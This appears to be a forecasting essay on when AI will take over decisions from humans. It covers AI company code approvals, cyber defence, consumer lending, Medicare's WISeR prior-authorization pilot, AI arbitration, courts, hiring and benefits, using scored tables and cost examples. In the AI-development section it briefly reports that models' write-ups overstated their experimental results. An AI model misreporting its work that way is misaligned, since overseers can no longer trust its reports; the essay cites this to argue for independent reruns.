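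Both groups have recently missed, the scenario's authors by expecting progress too fast and the panel by expecting it too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. The panel was surveyed in April and May, and its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. For the next two or three years, the faster forecast seems the better guide to what AI will be able to do.

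Capability on that scale would greatly change some of the factors. In the hospital example, cutting the AI's misses from 15 to 3 would raise the penalty at which doctors become cheaper from about 2.17 times to about 10.8 times (650,000 / 60,000), and few hospitals would expect a penalty that large. Such AI could also read old paper files and connect incompatible databases, obstacles like those that delayed mortgage scoring for decades. Where liability or measurability is the main obstacle, AI should therefore overcome it fairly quickly.

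Concerns about legitimacy are harder to resolve by making AI more accurate. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the *Loomis* ruling makes an exception for a sufficiently accurate machine. In the 2026 hiring experiment, if each further cut in wrongful rejections counted as much as the first, going from 10% to zero would add about 14 points, half of what job seekers gave for having a human make the final decision.

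The public cases also count against capability as the deciding factor. Software didn't need to be capable to be adopted, since governments handed harsh decisions to very crude programs. Nor was capability enough, since judges rejected tools that would have outperformed most judges in at least one large city.

If the AI Futures Project is right, most of the effect on handovers would still come after 2028. Laws and insurance policies take time to change, and Utah's pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, although the software was ready. The probabilities for 2032 should therefore depend on capability much more than those for 2028 do.

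More capable AI could even strengthen the legitimacy gate. A benefit claimant who can't afford a lawyer could use it to reconstruct old earnings and file an appeal in one evening. If 400,000 people had done that in 2016, Robodebt would probably have ended sooner. AI would help a prisoner in Louisiana much less, because he has no way to change his score.

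## AI development, security, lending, insurance and routine care: where AI is likely to decide first

The table applies the scoring rule from the three histories (the mean of the drivers times the lower gate) to eight types of decision. The legitimacy scores already allow for how much power objectors have. A criminal court, for example, can refuse to let software pass sentence, but hardly anyone outside an AI company has a say in who approves changes to the company's code. The last two columns give the forecast's probabilities of a handover by the end of each year shown.

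| Decision | Feedback speed | Measurability | Competition | Liability | Legitimacy | Score | 2028 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes and experiments at AI companies | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 60% | 85% |
| Response to a serious cyberattack | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 70% | 90% |
| Consumer loans other than mortgages | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 95% | 97% |
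| Mortgages | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 60% | 80% |
| Prior authorization: approvals | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 65% | 85% |
| Prior authorization: refusals | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 5% | 15% |
| Prescription renewals | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 5% | 30% |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 15% | 45% |

These scores are judgments too, and changing one gate by 0.1 could easily swap two neighbouring fields in the ranking. They also don't measure how far a field has already come. Consumer loans score lower than AI development but have a higher probability because lenders started decades ago.

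### Code changes and experiments at AI companies

Engineers at an AI company decide many times a day whether to accept a change to the code, and less often whether to start an experiment that uses thousands of chips for a week. Most code changes are trivial and easy to undo, so the forecast counts only expensive experiments and changes to systems in use. It excludes the decision to release a new model. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, but these companies publish little about who approves it or how closely anyone reads it.

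Feedback in AI development is quick, since automated tests run in minutes and many experiments give results within days. Those results are often numbers, such as a model's error rate, though a number doesn't always measure what the researchers cared about. Competition is as fierce as in any field covered here. A bad change mostly hurts the company itself, as Knight Capital's did, and outsiders have few legal rights over how a company writes its software.

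Two recent assessments of AI's research ability seem to disagree. In one, from November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The estimate is for well-specified tasks. METR used internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The research group Epoch AI had reported much weaker performance a month earlier in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

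Both findings can be right. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, of which researchers spend six writing code and running experiments and four deciding what to try. If AI does the first part five times as fast, the round takes 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 days, so research moves almost twice as fast even though AI has contributed no ideas. Deciding what to try now takes 77% of the time, up from 40%. A company racing its competitors will look for ways to shorten those four days, starting with any routine approvals.

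Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. A company that lets AI judge its own experiments therefore needs a separate program or a person to rerun some of them. These checks are possible at level 3, where people check samples.

The main reason for the 60% is that having a person read every change slows everything else down. The main doubt is whether anyone could show that a handover had happened. An engineer who clicks "approve" on 200 changes a day has surely not read them, but the forecast counts signed cases as level 1 or 2 unless records show otherwise, and companies have little reason to publish such records. Companies may also keep a person in charge of the most expensive experiments, since an hour of thought adds little time to a week of computing.

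### Cyber defence

Spam filters and antivirus programs have blocked messages and files without human approval for decades. By volume, security passed the threshold long ago, but nearly all of those decisions are small. The forecast is about larger decisions during a serious attack, such as disconnecting a hospital's server or installing an emergency fix on a system that thousands of people are using, which security staff usually want to approve.

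On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

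If a firm has 2,000 affected servers and its staff take ten minutes to check and approve the fix on each one, the work takes about 333 hours, or more than four working days for ten people. An attacker's program can try all 2,000 servers in that time without anyone's approval. Software that installs the fix on 20 servers, tests them, and then installs it on the rest could finish the same morning.

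Disconnecting a server is a similar choice. Suppose a break-in would cost $2 million and taking a healthy server offline would cost $50,000. Disconnecting is the better choice whenever the chance of a break-in is above

50,000 / (2,000,000 + 50,000) ≈ 2.4%

At a 5% chance, 19 of every 20 disconnections would be needless, but the policy would still save money. A person who approves each one would see a long run of false alarms, like the radiologists with their marked-up mammograms, and might well start dismissing the warnings.

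The PHP episode is weaker evidence for automation than it first seems. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had seen mass exploitation. Many site owners who updated by hand evidently had enough time. But they may not have five days next time, and no law can extend the deadline, because it depends on how soon attackers act.

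Cyber defence has a lower score than AI development but a higher probability for 2028, partly because organisations already trust software with the smaller decisions. The main doubt is that automatic defences can cause serious damage themselves. A faulty update that reaches every server at once could close a hospital just as an attack could, and one well-known failure like this might lead organisations to restore the approval step for a few years.

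### Consumer lending

Software has very probably made most decisions on American consumer loans for some time. Upstart's figures and the almost fully automated car lenders suggest this, although other car lenders still use people. We put the chance that at least one large country has already passed the threshold at about 90%. Our remaining doubt is mostly about refusals, because lenders publish how many of their loans software approved but seldom publish whether software or a person rejected the other applications.

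Newer AI can also read documents. A scorecard can only use data entered in set fields, so an employee had to find a self-employed applicant's income in tax returns and bank statements first. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, says AI agents now interpret scattered financial data or an invoice in a foreign language. Fixed rules still handle questions with a definite answer, such as whether the bank lends to businesses in a particular country. Institutions often start by giving the agent a narrow group of simple cases and widen it as the agent proves accurate, while unusual cases go to a person.

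That reviewer's job also changes, because the agent has already gathered and analysed the information by the time a complex case arrives. Wehmeyer told Mills that the reviewer should be able to see what the agent used, so that the review doesn't become "a rubber stamp". He also warned that the share of cases handled without a person is an easy target for managers to pursue, and that it can rise while the bank approves more bad loans. He sells tools for monitoring this, but his point is sound, because a lender that raised its automation rate from 80% to 95% would have to wait a year or more to see from defaults whether it had automated too much.

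Sending the hard cases to people may be a mistake anyway, since the car lender's underwriters did worst against the program on those loans, though the pandemic is still the best argument for keeping underwriters involved.

Mortgages are closer to the threshold, and a small increase would be enough to cross it. By the rough estimate in the history of credit scoring, software settled about 48 of every 100 American applications in 2023. Much of the work people still do is collecting and checking documents, which newer AI does well. But lenders that follow Freddie Mac's practice of referring doubtful borrowers to an underwriter will keep people involved in many refusals, so the estimated probability for 2028 is only 60%.

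### Medicare's pilot and two of its patients

Private American health insurers often require prior authorization, their approval of a treatment before a doctor gives it. Traditional Medicare rarely did so until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Each state has one private vendor that reviews requests with the help of AI. A doctor may treat the patient first, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

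For several years, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February, his clinic unexpectedly told him that he needed approval first (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). He went home and came back about a month later for the injection. The two round trips took ten hours. The clinic wanted a third visit to record how he felt, but he didn't go.

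Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, reports that doctors for Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, asked three times for approval of an injection that was part of a back procedure. They added more documents but were refused each time. Magnuson learned only at the third refusal that AI had made the decision.

Under the government's rules, that shouldn't happen. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a vendor's clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before the vendor refuses it. The guide also lets a vendor refuse a request that has technical errors or missing information, but doesn't repeat the requirement there. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explicitly requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. Neither document requires a clinician to confirm an approval. Magnuson's account alone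 doesn't show whether he heard only about the step before the clinician's review or the vendor skipped that review.

### What the records add

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's files and began publishing them in September. The files describe a programme that struggled to answer requests on time. Vendors were supposed to reply within three days, but one request had waited 83 days. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, the vendor in Washington, refused more than it approved.

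Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes a later batch of documents, which includes warnings from CMS to four of the six vendors. In February CMS told the New Jersey vendor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. The vendor took responsibility for the backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. In March CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". The guide requires a detailed explanation with each refusal, so a doctor who receives a blank letter has no sign that a clinician saw the case. A software fault could also produce a blank letter, even if a clinician had reviewed the case.

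Much of the suffering seems to have come from waiting, and AI's judgment may have had little to do with it. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request in the meantime. Yet by March, according to EFF, doctors in Ohio were describing patients who cried in pain while they waited for an answer. Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's medical system showing that urgent approvals, which used to take one day, were taking 15 to 20.

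Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections in the first half of the year than trends elsewhere predicted, and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments in the study. The gap was widest in the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

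Both are plausible. Medicare's advisers estimate that it spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of little or no benefit. But federal investigators reported the same year that 13% of refusals by private Medicare plans were for requests that met Medicare's requirements, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare's new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*. If that share also held for the 20,000 refusals, which nobody has shown, about 2,600 would have been wrong.

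### Who decides in practice

Medicare has handed much of the decision to the vendors, whatever their clinicians do. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, explains that when a vendor refuses a request, the contractor that pays Medicare's bills denies the claim. Providers and patients can appeal, and doctors can resubmit as often as they like. But for the initial decision, Medicare has kept formal authority and given real authority to the vendor, much as the German lender did with SCHUFA. Hanson reports that the audit office concluded that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

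It is harder to establish whether the vendor's software or its clinician makes the refusal. CMS says the reviewing clinicians work for the vendors. The best numbers come from Texas, where the vendor is Cohere Health. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives an approval rate of roughly 62% on first submission, rising to 84% after Cohere's physicians review the requests. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the increase as humans approving requests the AI had refused.

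On that reading, the software approves 62 of every 100 requests and leaves 38 to physicians, who approve 22 and refuse 16. The physicians depart from the software's result in 58% of the cases they see, so they are far from automatically confirming it. However, if some of the 22 were resubmissions with better paperwork, the figures are much weaker evidence of the physicians' independence.

Texas therefore looks like level 3 for most approvals and level 1 or 2 for refusals. Washington is harder to classify. Virtix, which reviews requests there, applies the same national coverage rules but refused more than half of its requests, compared with about 16% in Texas. Local rules, the mix of treatments and the quality of the paperwork might explain some of that gap, but a patient's chances of approval also seem to depend on which company reviews the file. Records of how many minutes Virtix's clinicians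 spend on each refusal would help a great deal, but nobody has published any. Until somebody does, the forecast counts Virtix's refusals as human decisions by convention.

### What a refusal is worth to a vendor

Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. It pays the WISeR vendors a share of what each refusal saves, and nothing for an approval. Suppose Medicare typically spends $1,000 on a treatment, and in 2025, before the pilot, it denied 10% of claims for that treatment as medically unnecessary. By the formula in the guide from CMS, a refusal that stands earns the vendor

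0.25 × $1,000 × (1 − 0.10) × quality multiplier = $225

with a good quality score. (Some accounts put the share at up to 20%, but the guide from May 2026 says 25%.) The multiplier falls to 0.95 for a middling score and never goes below 0.90, so a vendor with the worst possible score still gets $202.50.

That is a feeble penalty. If a vendor has *N* refusals that stand and adds *k* careless ones that also stand, its income rises even in the lowest quality band as long as

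0.90 × (*N* + *k*) > *N*

or *k* > *N*/9. A vendor that cut corners and refused 12% more people would come out ahead.

CMS has other safeguards. A vendor earns nothing if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and gets approval, or if someone wins an appeal. It gets one payment per patient for each treatment and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end the contract. These safeguards protect patients whose doctors persist, but a busy clinic may give up on a $1,000 treatment, just as Curry didn't go back for his third appointment.

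The vendor still has less incentive to refuse treatment than a private insurer, which keeps the whole $1,000 when it refuses a $1,000 treatment. But a private insurer can lose customers to a rival with a better reputation, while Washington's Medicare patients can't switch vendors unless they leave traditional Medicare or seek treatment in another state.

The formula also affects which doctors have to request approval. Doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and get 90% of them approved are exempt for a year or more. If such a doctor submitted 100 requests, a vendor might refuse ten, worth a total of $2,250 to it, so exempting the doctor is profitable for the vendor only if each review costs more than $22.50. A vendor whose AI makes reviews very cheap has less reason to want doctors to qualify.

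### Why approvals move before refusals

Several states have written the approve-only rule into law for health insurers. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes Georgia's Senate Bill 444, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law expressly lets insurers use AI in making decisions, but AI can't issue a refusal until a qualified human has reviewed the case with a clinician in the relevant field, and it can't overrule that clinician. Insurers don't have to tell patients that they use AI. A law firm counted four more states with new laws or restrictions between April and July.

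These laws change which tasks are worth paying a person to do. For example, an insurer might receive 1,000 requests for a $1,000 treatment, and it would cost $40 to have a clinician review each request.

| Requests | Chance that a clinician would refuse | Cost of reviewing them | Saved by refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| 200 | 20% | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| 200 | 90% | $8,000 | $180,000 |

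Reviewing the first 600 loses money, so the insurer lets software approve them. The last 200 are nearly as predictable, and software could refuse them for almost nothing, but the law requires a human review of each refusal, at a cost of $40, however confident the software is. The insurer ends up with 60% of its decisions at level 3 and no automated refusals. Better software will find more requests that aren't worth reviewing, so automated approvals will keep growing and the number of human reviews will fall towards the number of refusals.

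The other factors also favour automating approvals. Approvals provoke few lawsuits or demands for a human and, unlike refusals, leave an outcome that someone can check later. CMS has said it wants to move towards faster "auto-approvals", according to the law firm Clark Hill.

The forecast gives a 55% chance that software will make half of all prior authorization decisions, approvals and refusals combined, by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2032. If insurers approve 84% of requests, as in Texas, software could reach half by settling about 60% of the approvals, even if people decided every refusal. Cohere's first-pass rate would be high enough, provided no person looked at those requests. However, Texas is only one state, and WISeR covers a tiny part of American medicine.

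However, insurers may stop requiring approval in easy cases, leaving only the doubtful requests, which go to people. Think Global Health notes that commercial insurers such as UnitedHealthcare have recently scaled back prior authorization, and WISeR's exemptions have a similar effect. WISeR itself may not last either. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had already approved a bill to cut off its funding, though that bill stalled. The law that temporarily funds the pilot expires on 11 December 2026, as Hanson points out, and the next spending bill could end the pilot.

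Refusals get only 5% and 15%. They would have to be handed to AI first in a country whose law doesn't require a clinician, or where patients have little power to object. Robodebt shows that this can happen quickly.

### Renewals, simple prescriptions and screening

Doctors still decide nearly all prescription renewals. Doctronic's software, which is being piloted in one state, passes more than a quarter of its cases to a doctor. Even if software like it spread across the United States, it would have to receive about 70% of all renewal requests to decide half of them without a doctor, which is far more than the pilot receives.

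The 30% estimate for 2032 rests mainly on the shortage of doctors and the low cost of a renewal once the software exists. A government that pays for its citizens' medicines could also switch a whole country to automated renewals at once, which no American state can do. The main doubt concerns drugs like blood thinners, whose renewal can be fatal. They account for a minority of renewals, but a few deaths could stop the automation of harmless ones as well.

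Simple first prescriptions, such as Nolla's acne creams, should come later, because the software also has to make the diagnosis. We give them a 3% chance by 2028 and a 20% chance by 2032. The forecast doesn't count the lowest-stakes prescriptions, which regulators will find easiest to permit.

Screening has better evidence behind it, but IDx-DR is not used often enough. If American use has to grow 500-fold from its mid-2023 level to pass the threshold, it has to double about nine times. It would have to double about every seven months to get there by the end of 2028, or about every thirteen months to get there by the end of 2032. The slower pace is quite possible for a technology that was growing exponentially, provided clinics stop losing money on the scans.

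A country with a national screening programme could move much faster than that, since one health ministry buys for everyone and already keeps the images. It would also employ the specialists who read those images now, and they would have good reason to ask who will be responsible for missed cases.

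## Courts, hiring, benefits and weapons: where humans may keep the final say longer

Many of these decisions go against someone who can't choose another court, benefits office or army. A person may keep signing them long after software has begun to settle them, so the table gives two probabilities for each year. The first is the chance of a handover by the same test as before. The second, in brackets, is the chance that software in practice settles more than half of the cases in at least one large country, whoever signs.

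| Decision | Feedback speed | Measurability | Competition | Liability | Legitimacy | Score | 2028 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at incoming missiles | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 35% (85%) | 55% (95%) |
| Benefits: awards under fixed rules | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 75% (80%) | 90% (92%) |
| Small business disputes in arbitration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3% (15%) | 15% (45%) |
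| Hiring: first-round rejections | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 30% (65%) | 55% (85%) |
| Benefits: refusals, cuts and debts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 12% (25%) | 25% (45%) |
| Choosing people as military targets | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 3% (15%) | 15% (35%) |
| Disputed small claims in court | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1% (5%) | 5% (25%) |
| Prison sentences and parole | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | <1% (2%) | 2% (8%) |

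The figures in brackets are rougher because hardly any institution publishes how long its reviewers spend on a case or how often they change the result.

### An arbitrator that drafts the award

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private outsider settle their dispute and to accept the result. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest private arbitration provider, opened its AI arbitrator in November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service began with two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the process.

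1. The claimant files online, describes the dispute, names the sum it wants and pays $2,500.
2. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back.
3. The claimant submits evidence and arguments, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. Each has ten business days.
4. The software summarises the claims and evidence, and both sides can comment on the summaries.
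5. The software picks a human arbitrator from the association's list. Either side can object, for example because of bias.
6. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.
7. The human arbitrator signs the award, normally within five business days of the deadline for comments. After that, the parties can ask only for corrections of slips such as arithmetic errors.

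The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025). Deciding cases on documents alone avoids having to judge which witness to believe. Past awards are expert opinions, though, which makes them weaker labels. Law360 (2025) points out that few other fields have a comparable collection of documents-only cases, which makes the tool harder to extend.

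The association advertises results 20–25% sooner and 35–45% cheaper. But the tool hadn't produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so the savings the association was advertising by then can't have come from finished cases. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) gives another projection from the association, of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised time saving. The deadlines above add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, without the time for comments, so a case could finish in 45 days only if the parties filed early.

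On 10 March 2026, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator still handled only construction cases (American Arbitration Association, *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026)). It has since opened to commercial disputes, again with two parties and no hearing (American Arbitration Association, *AI Arbitrator*). The association expects to extend it to consumer and employment disputes eventually.

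### What consent can and can't do

Consent makes it legitimate for AI to decide a dispute because the people who might object agreed to the process before they knew who would win. Two building firms arguing over an invoice are also fairly equal, and either can insist on a human, whereas a defendant in a criminal court has none of these protections.

The need for consent also keeps the number of cases down. A firm that owes money often gains from delay, so it has little reason to agree to a faster process. If each side would agree in 30% of disputes, and their choices were independent, both would agree in only 9%. Companies can get around this by writing the AI arbitrator into their contracts before any dispute arises. Two builders have a real choice about accepting such a term, but people signing job or phone contracts mostly don't. In those cases AI can be given the decision only because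 the weaker side has little power to object, as with Robodebt.

Consent doesn't settle who actually decides, either. The association insists that a human always makes the decision, yet under its own rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. They never see the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or just signed it. The $2,500 has to cover both the association's costs and the arbitrator's pay. If $1,500 went to an arbitrator who charges $500 an hour, it would pay for three hours to read everything. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries that arbitrators will drift from reasoning about a case to validating the machine's reasoning, and a fee like that encourages them to do so.

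Courts have started to enforce limits on delegating decisions to AI. A Quebec arbitrator dismissed a medical clinic's claim for C$1.2 million in an award whose legal citations were all fictitious. In April 2026 a court annulled the award, inferring from the fake citations that he had improperly delegated his decision to AI (Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026)). He told a trade journal that he had written the award himself and asked an AI tool only to add authorities, which he didn't check. Courts will catch fewer people through fake citations as the software improves, because an arbitrator who signs a flawless draft unread leaves no such evidence.

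Some laws also bar AI from deciding arbitrations, even if the parties consent. In France, only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator. California's SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). A losing party in California could argue that a preliminary decision by AI is such a delegation. The association would presumably answer that its arbitrator is free to rewrite everything.

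It is unsettled whether federal law would enforce an arbitration award made by AI without a human arbitrator. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes law professor Amy Schmitz, who questions whether such an award would be enforceable. Another law professor, David Horton, thinks an outright state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law, which protects private arbitration agreements. A case accusing an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute could have clarified the law, but a federal court dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction.

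Liability is hardly an obstacle, since parties who use the association's rules agree that neither it nor the arbitrator can be held liable. The forecast for 2028 is low because the association treats the human signature as what makes the tool legitimate. It rises to 15% for 2032 because businesses with many small disputes may ask for a cheaper version in which a human steps in only on appeal. If that doesn't happen, the most likely outcome is a human arbitrator who signs nearly everything, which is why the figure in brackets is 45%.

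### Estonia never had a robot judge

In 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. The story spread widely, but in 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that the project had ever existed. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), a survey current to March 2026, found courts using AI mainly for support. One program transcribes hearings with about 92% accuracy, and clerks correct the text. Another removes personal details from judgments.

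Estonia's closest thing to a robot judge is a procedure for money claims of up to €8,000. Software prepares payment orders from what the parties enter and issues them automatically, with the force of a judgment. Staff still check things like jurisdiction and whether the documents reached the debtor. A debtor who disputes the claim can object and have it heard in the usual way, so the software mostly handles debts that nobody contests. The forecast excludes such orders, and Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, is also too small to count toward it.

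Estonia's courts plan to go further and have AI help draft decisions in standardised cases by 2030, with the judge still responsible. The chief justice said in 2020 that AI might one day settle some standard matters from beginning to end, with people involved only in disputes or appeals (level 3).

### China and the UAE

China's courts have used software far longer and on a much larger scale. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the 206 System analyses the facts of criminal cases, checks evidence against standard requirements and proposes a range of sentences, though judges still pass the sentence. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that bars AI from deciding in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes, and lets judges decline its help.

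How free the judges are in practice is less clear. Earlier that year, the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges who rejected the software's recommendation had to explain why in writing. If accepting a recommendation takes a minute and rejecting it takes half an hour, a busy judge will reject fewer. Kentucky's judges faced no such burden and overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. Requiring written explanations may therefore shift more real authority to the software than improving its predictions would.

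The UAE launched a judicial platform on 28 July 2026 that reads case files, finds precedents, helps judges draft documents and gives them recommendations. The government says judges will keep their independent judgment. With roughly 11 million people, the UAE is just large enough to count. A government that can equip all of its courts at once could also quickly change how work is divided between judges and AI.

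The figures for small claims are still only 1% and 5%, mainly because the law in most countries reserves judgments for judges. The 2032 figure could prove too low if a country with a huge backlog let people choose between a machine's ruling this week and a judge's next year. The robot-judge experiments suggest that people would accept a machine's ruling more readily if they got a hearing and clear reasons. Quiet reliance on AI drafts is much more likely than formal machine rulings, because a judge who gets a finished draft with every file has the same reasons to stop checking as the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

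### Who turned down the job application?

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job. Spending a minute on each application would take a recruiter about 17 hours. If software ranks the applications and the recruiter spends three minutes on each of the top 50, the work takes two and a half hours. The software has then rejected the other 950 applicants, because nobody read their applications, even though the employer can truthfully describe the ranking as advice.

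Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage applications. Every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday denies the claim and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

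In July 2024 a federal judge in California let *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of employers who had allegedly delegated part of their screening to its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action open to applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The first matters more here because it means a vendor can't necessarily escape a lawsuit by describing its product as advice.

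Mobley could only infer from the hour his rejection arrived that no human had read his application. American lenders have to give a refused borrower the main reasons, but employers generally don't owe a rejected applicant any explanation. The rejection e-mail usually comes from the employer, whichever program ranked the applicants. The employer may not know why the program ranked someone low, and the vendor doesn't deal with the applicant. The German borrower had the same problem with her lender and SCHUFA.

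Employers have trouble measuring how good their rejections are because they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed, and this slows the handover to AI. Competition and the volume of applications push employers toward automation, and both pressures grow as applicants use AI to apply for more jobs. The forecast therefore gives a 65% chance that software will decide most first-round rejections in practice by the end of 2028, but only a 30% chance that anyone could show it. Logs of which applications a recruiter opened would be enough evidence, and they would most likely become public through a lawsuit like Mobley's. However, a large award against a vendor could lead employers to put people back in the process.

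Managers may keep the final choice among interviewed candidates longer, because they have to work with the person hired and interviewing five people costs little compared with a year's salary. The estimate for handing this choice to AI is 2% for 2028 and 10% for 2032.

### Paying benefits and stopping them

Software already awards some benefits by itself where the rules are fixed, such as a payment that depends only on a child's age and the parents' address. Sweden changed its law in 2018 to state that public agencies may make decisions automatically. It is unclear whether fixed-rule awards make up more than half of all awards in any country, since disability and hardship claims still need someone to weigh the evidence.

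Backlogs make automatic awards attractive. The office that receives 1,050 cases a month and can decide 1,000 has 3,000 waiting. If software granted 30% of new claims, staff would have 735 a month left to decide. The office could then clear the backlog in less than a year without refusing anyone automatically.

Stopping a benefit also saves money, but due process limits how a government can do it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments, because they may have nothing else to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It weighed what the person stands to lose, how far another safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

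The second case leaves more room for software, especially as software improves. Suppose an agency wants to stop 10,000 payments, and having a human check each one costs $50, or $500,000 in all. If the software is wrong about 5% of people and the check catches four in five of those mistakes, it protects 400 people at $1,250 each. That is worth paying if a wrongly stopped payment costs someone $3,000 in debts and late rent. If the software is wrong about only 0.5%, each mistake prevented costs $12,500. On this reasoning, accurate enough software no longer needs a human check beforehand. But this depends on measuring the error rate honestly, and the agency that saves the money is usually the one that measures it.

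Robodebt makes other governments more cautious, at least those that remember its consequences. Liability and legitimacy therefore score only 0.5 and 0.6 for refusals, cuts and debts. The forecast still puts the chance of a handover by 2032 at 25%, because some governments will have tight budgets and claimants are easy to overrule.

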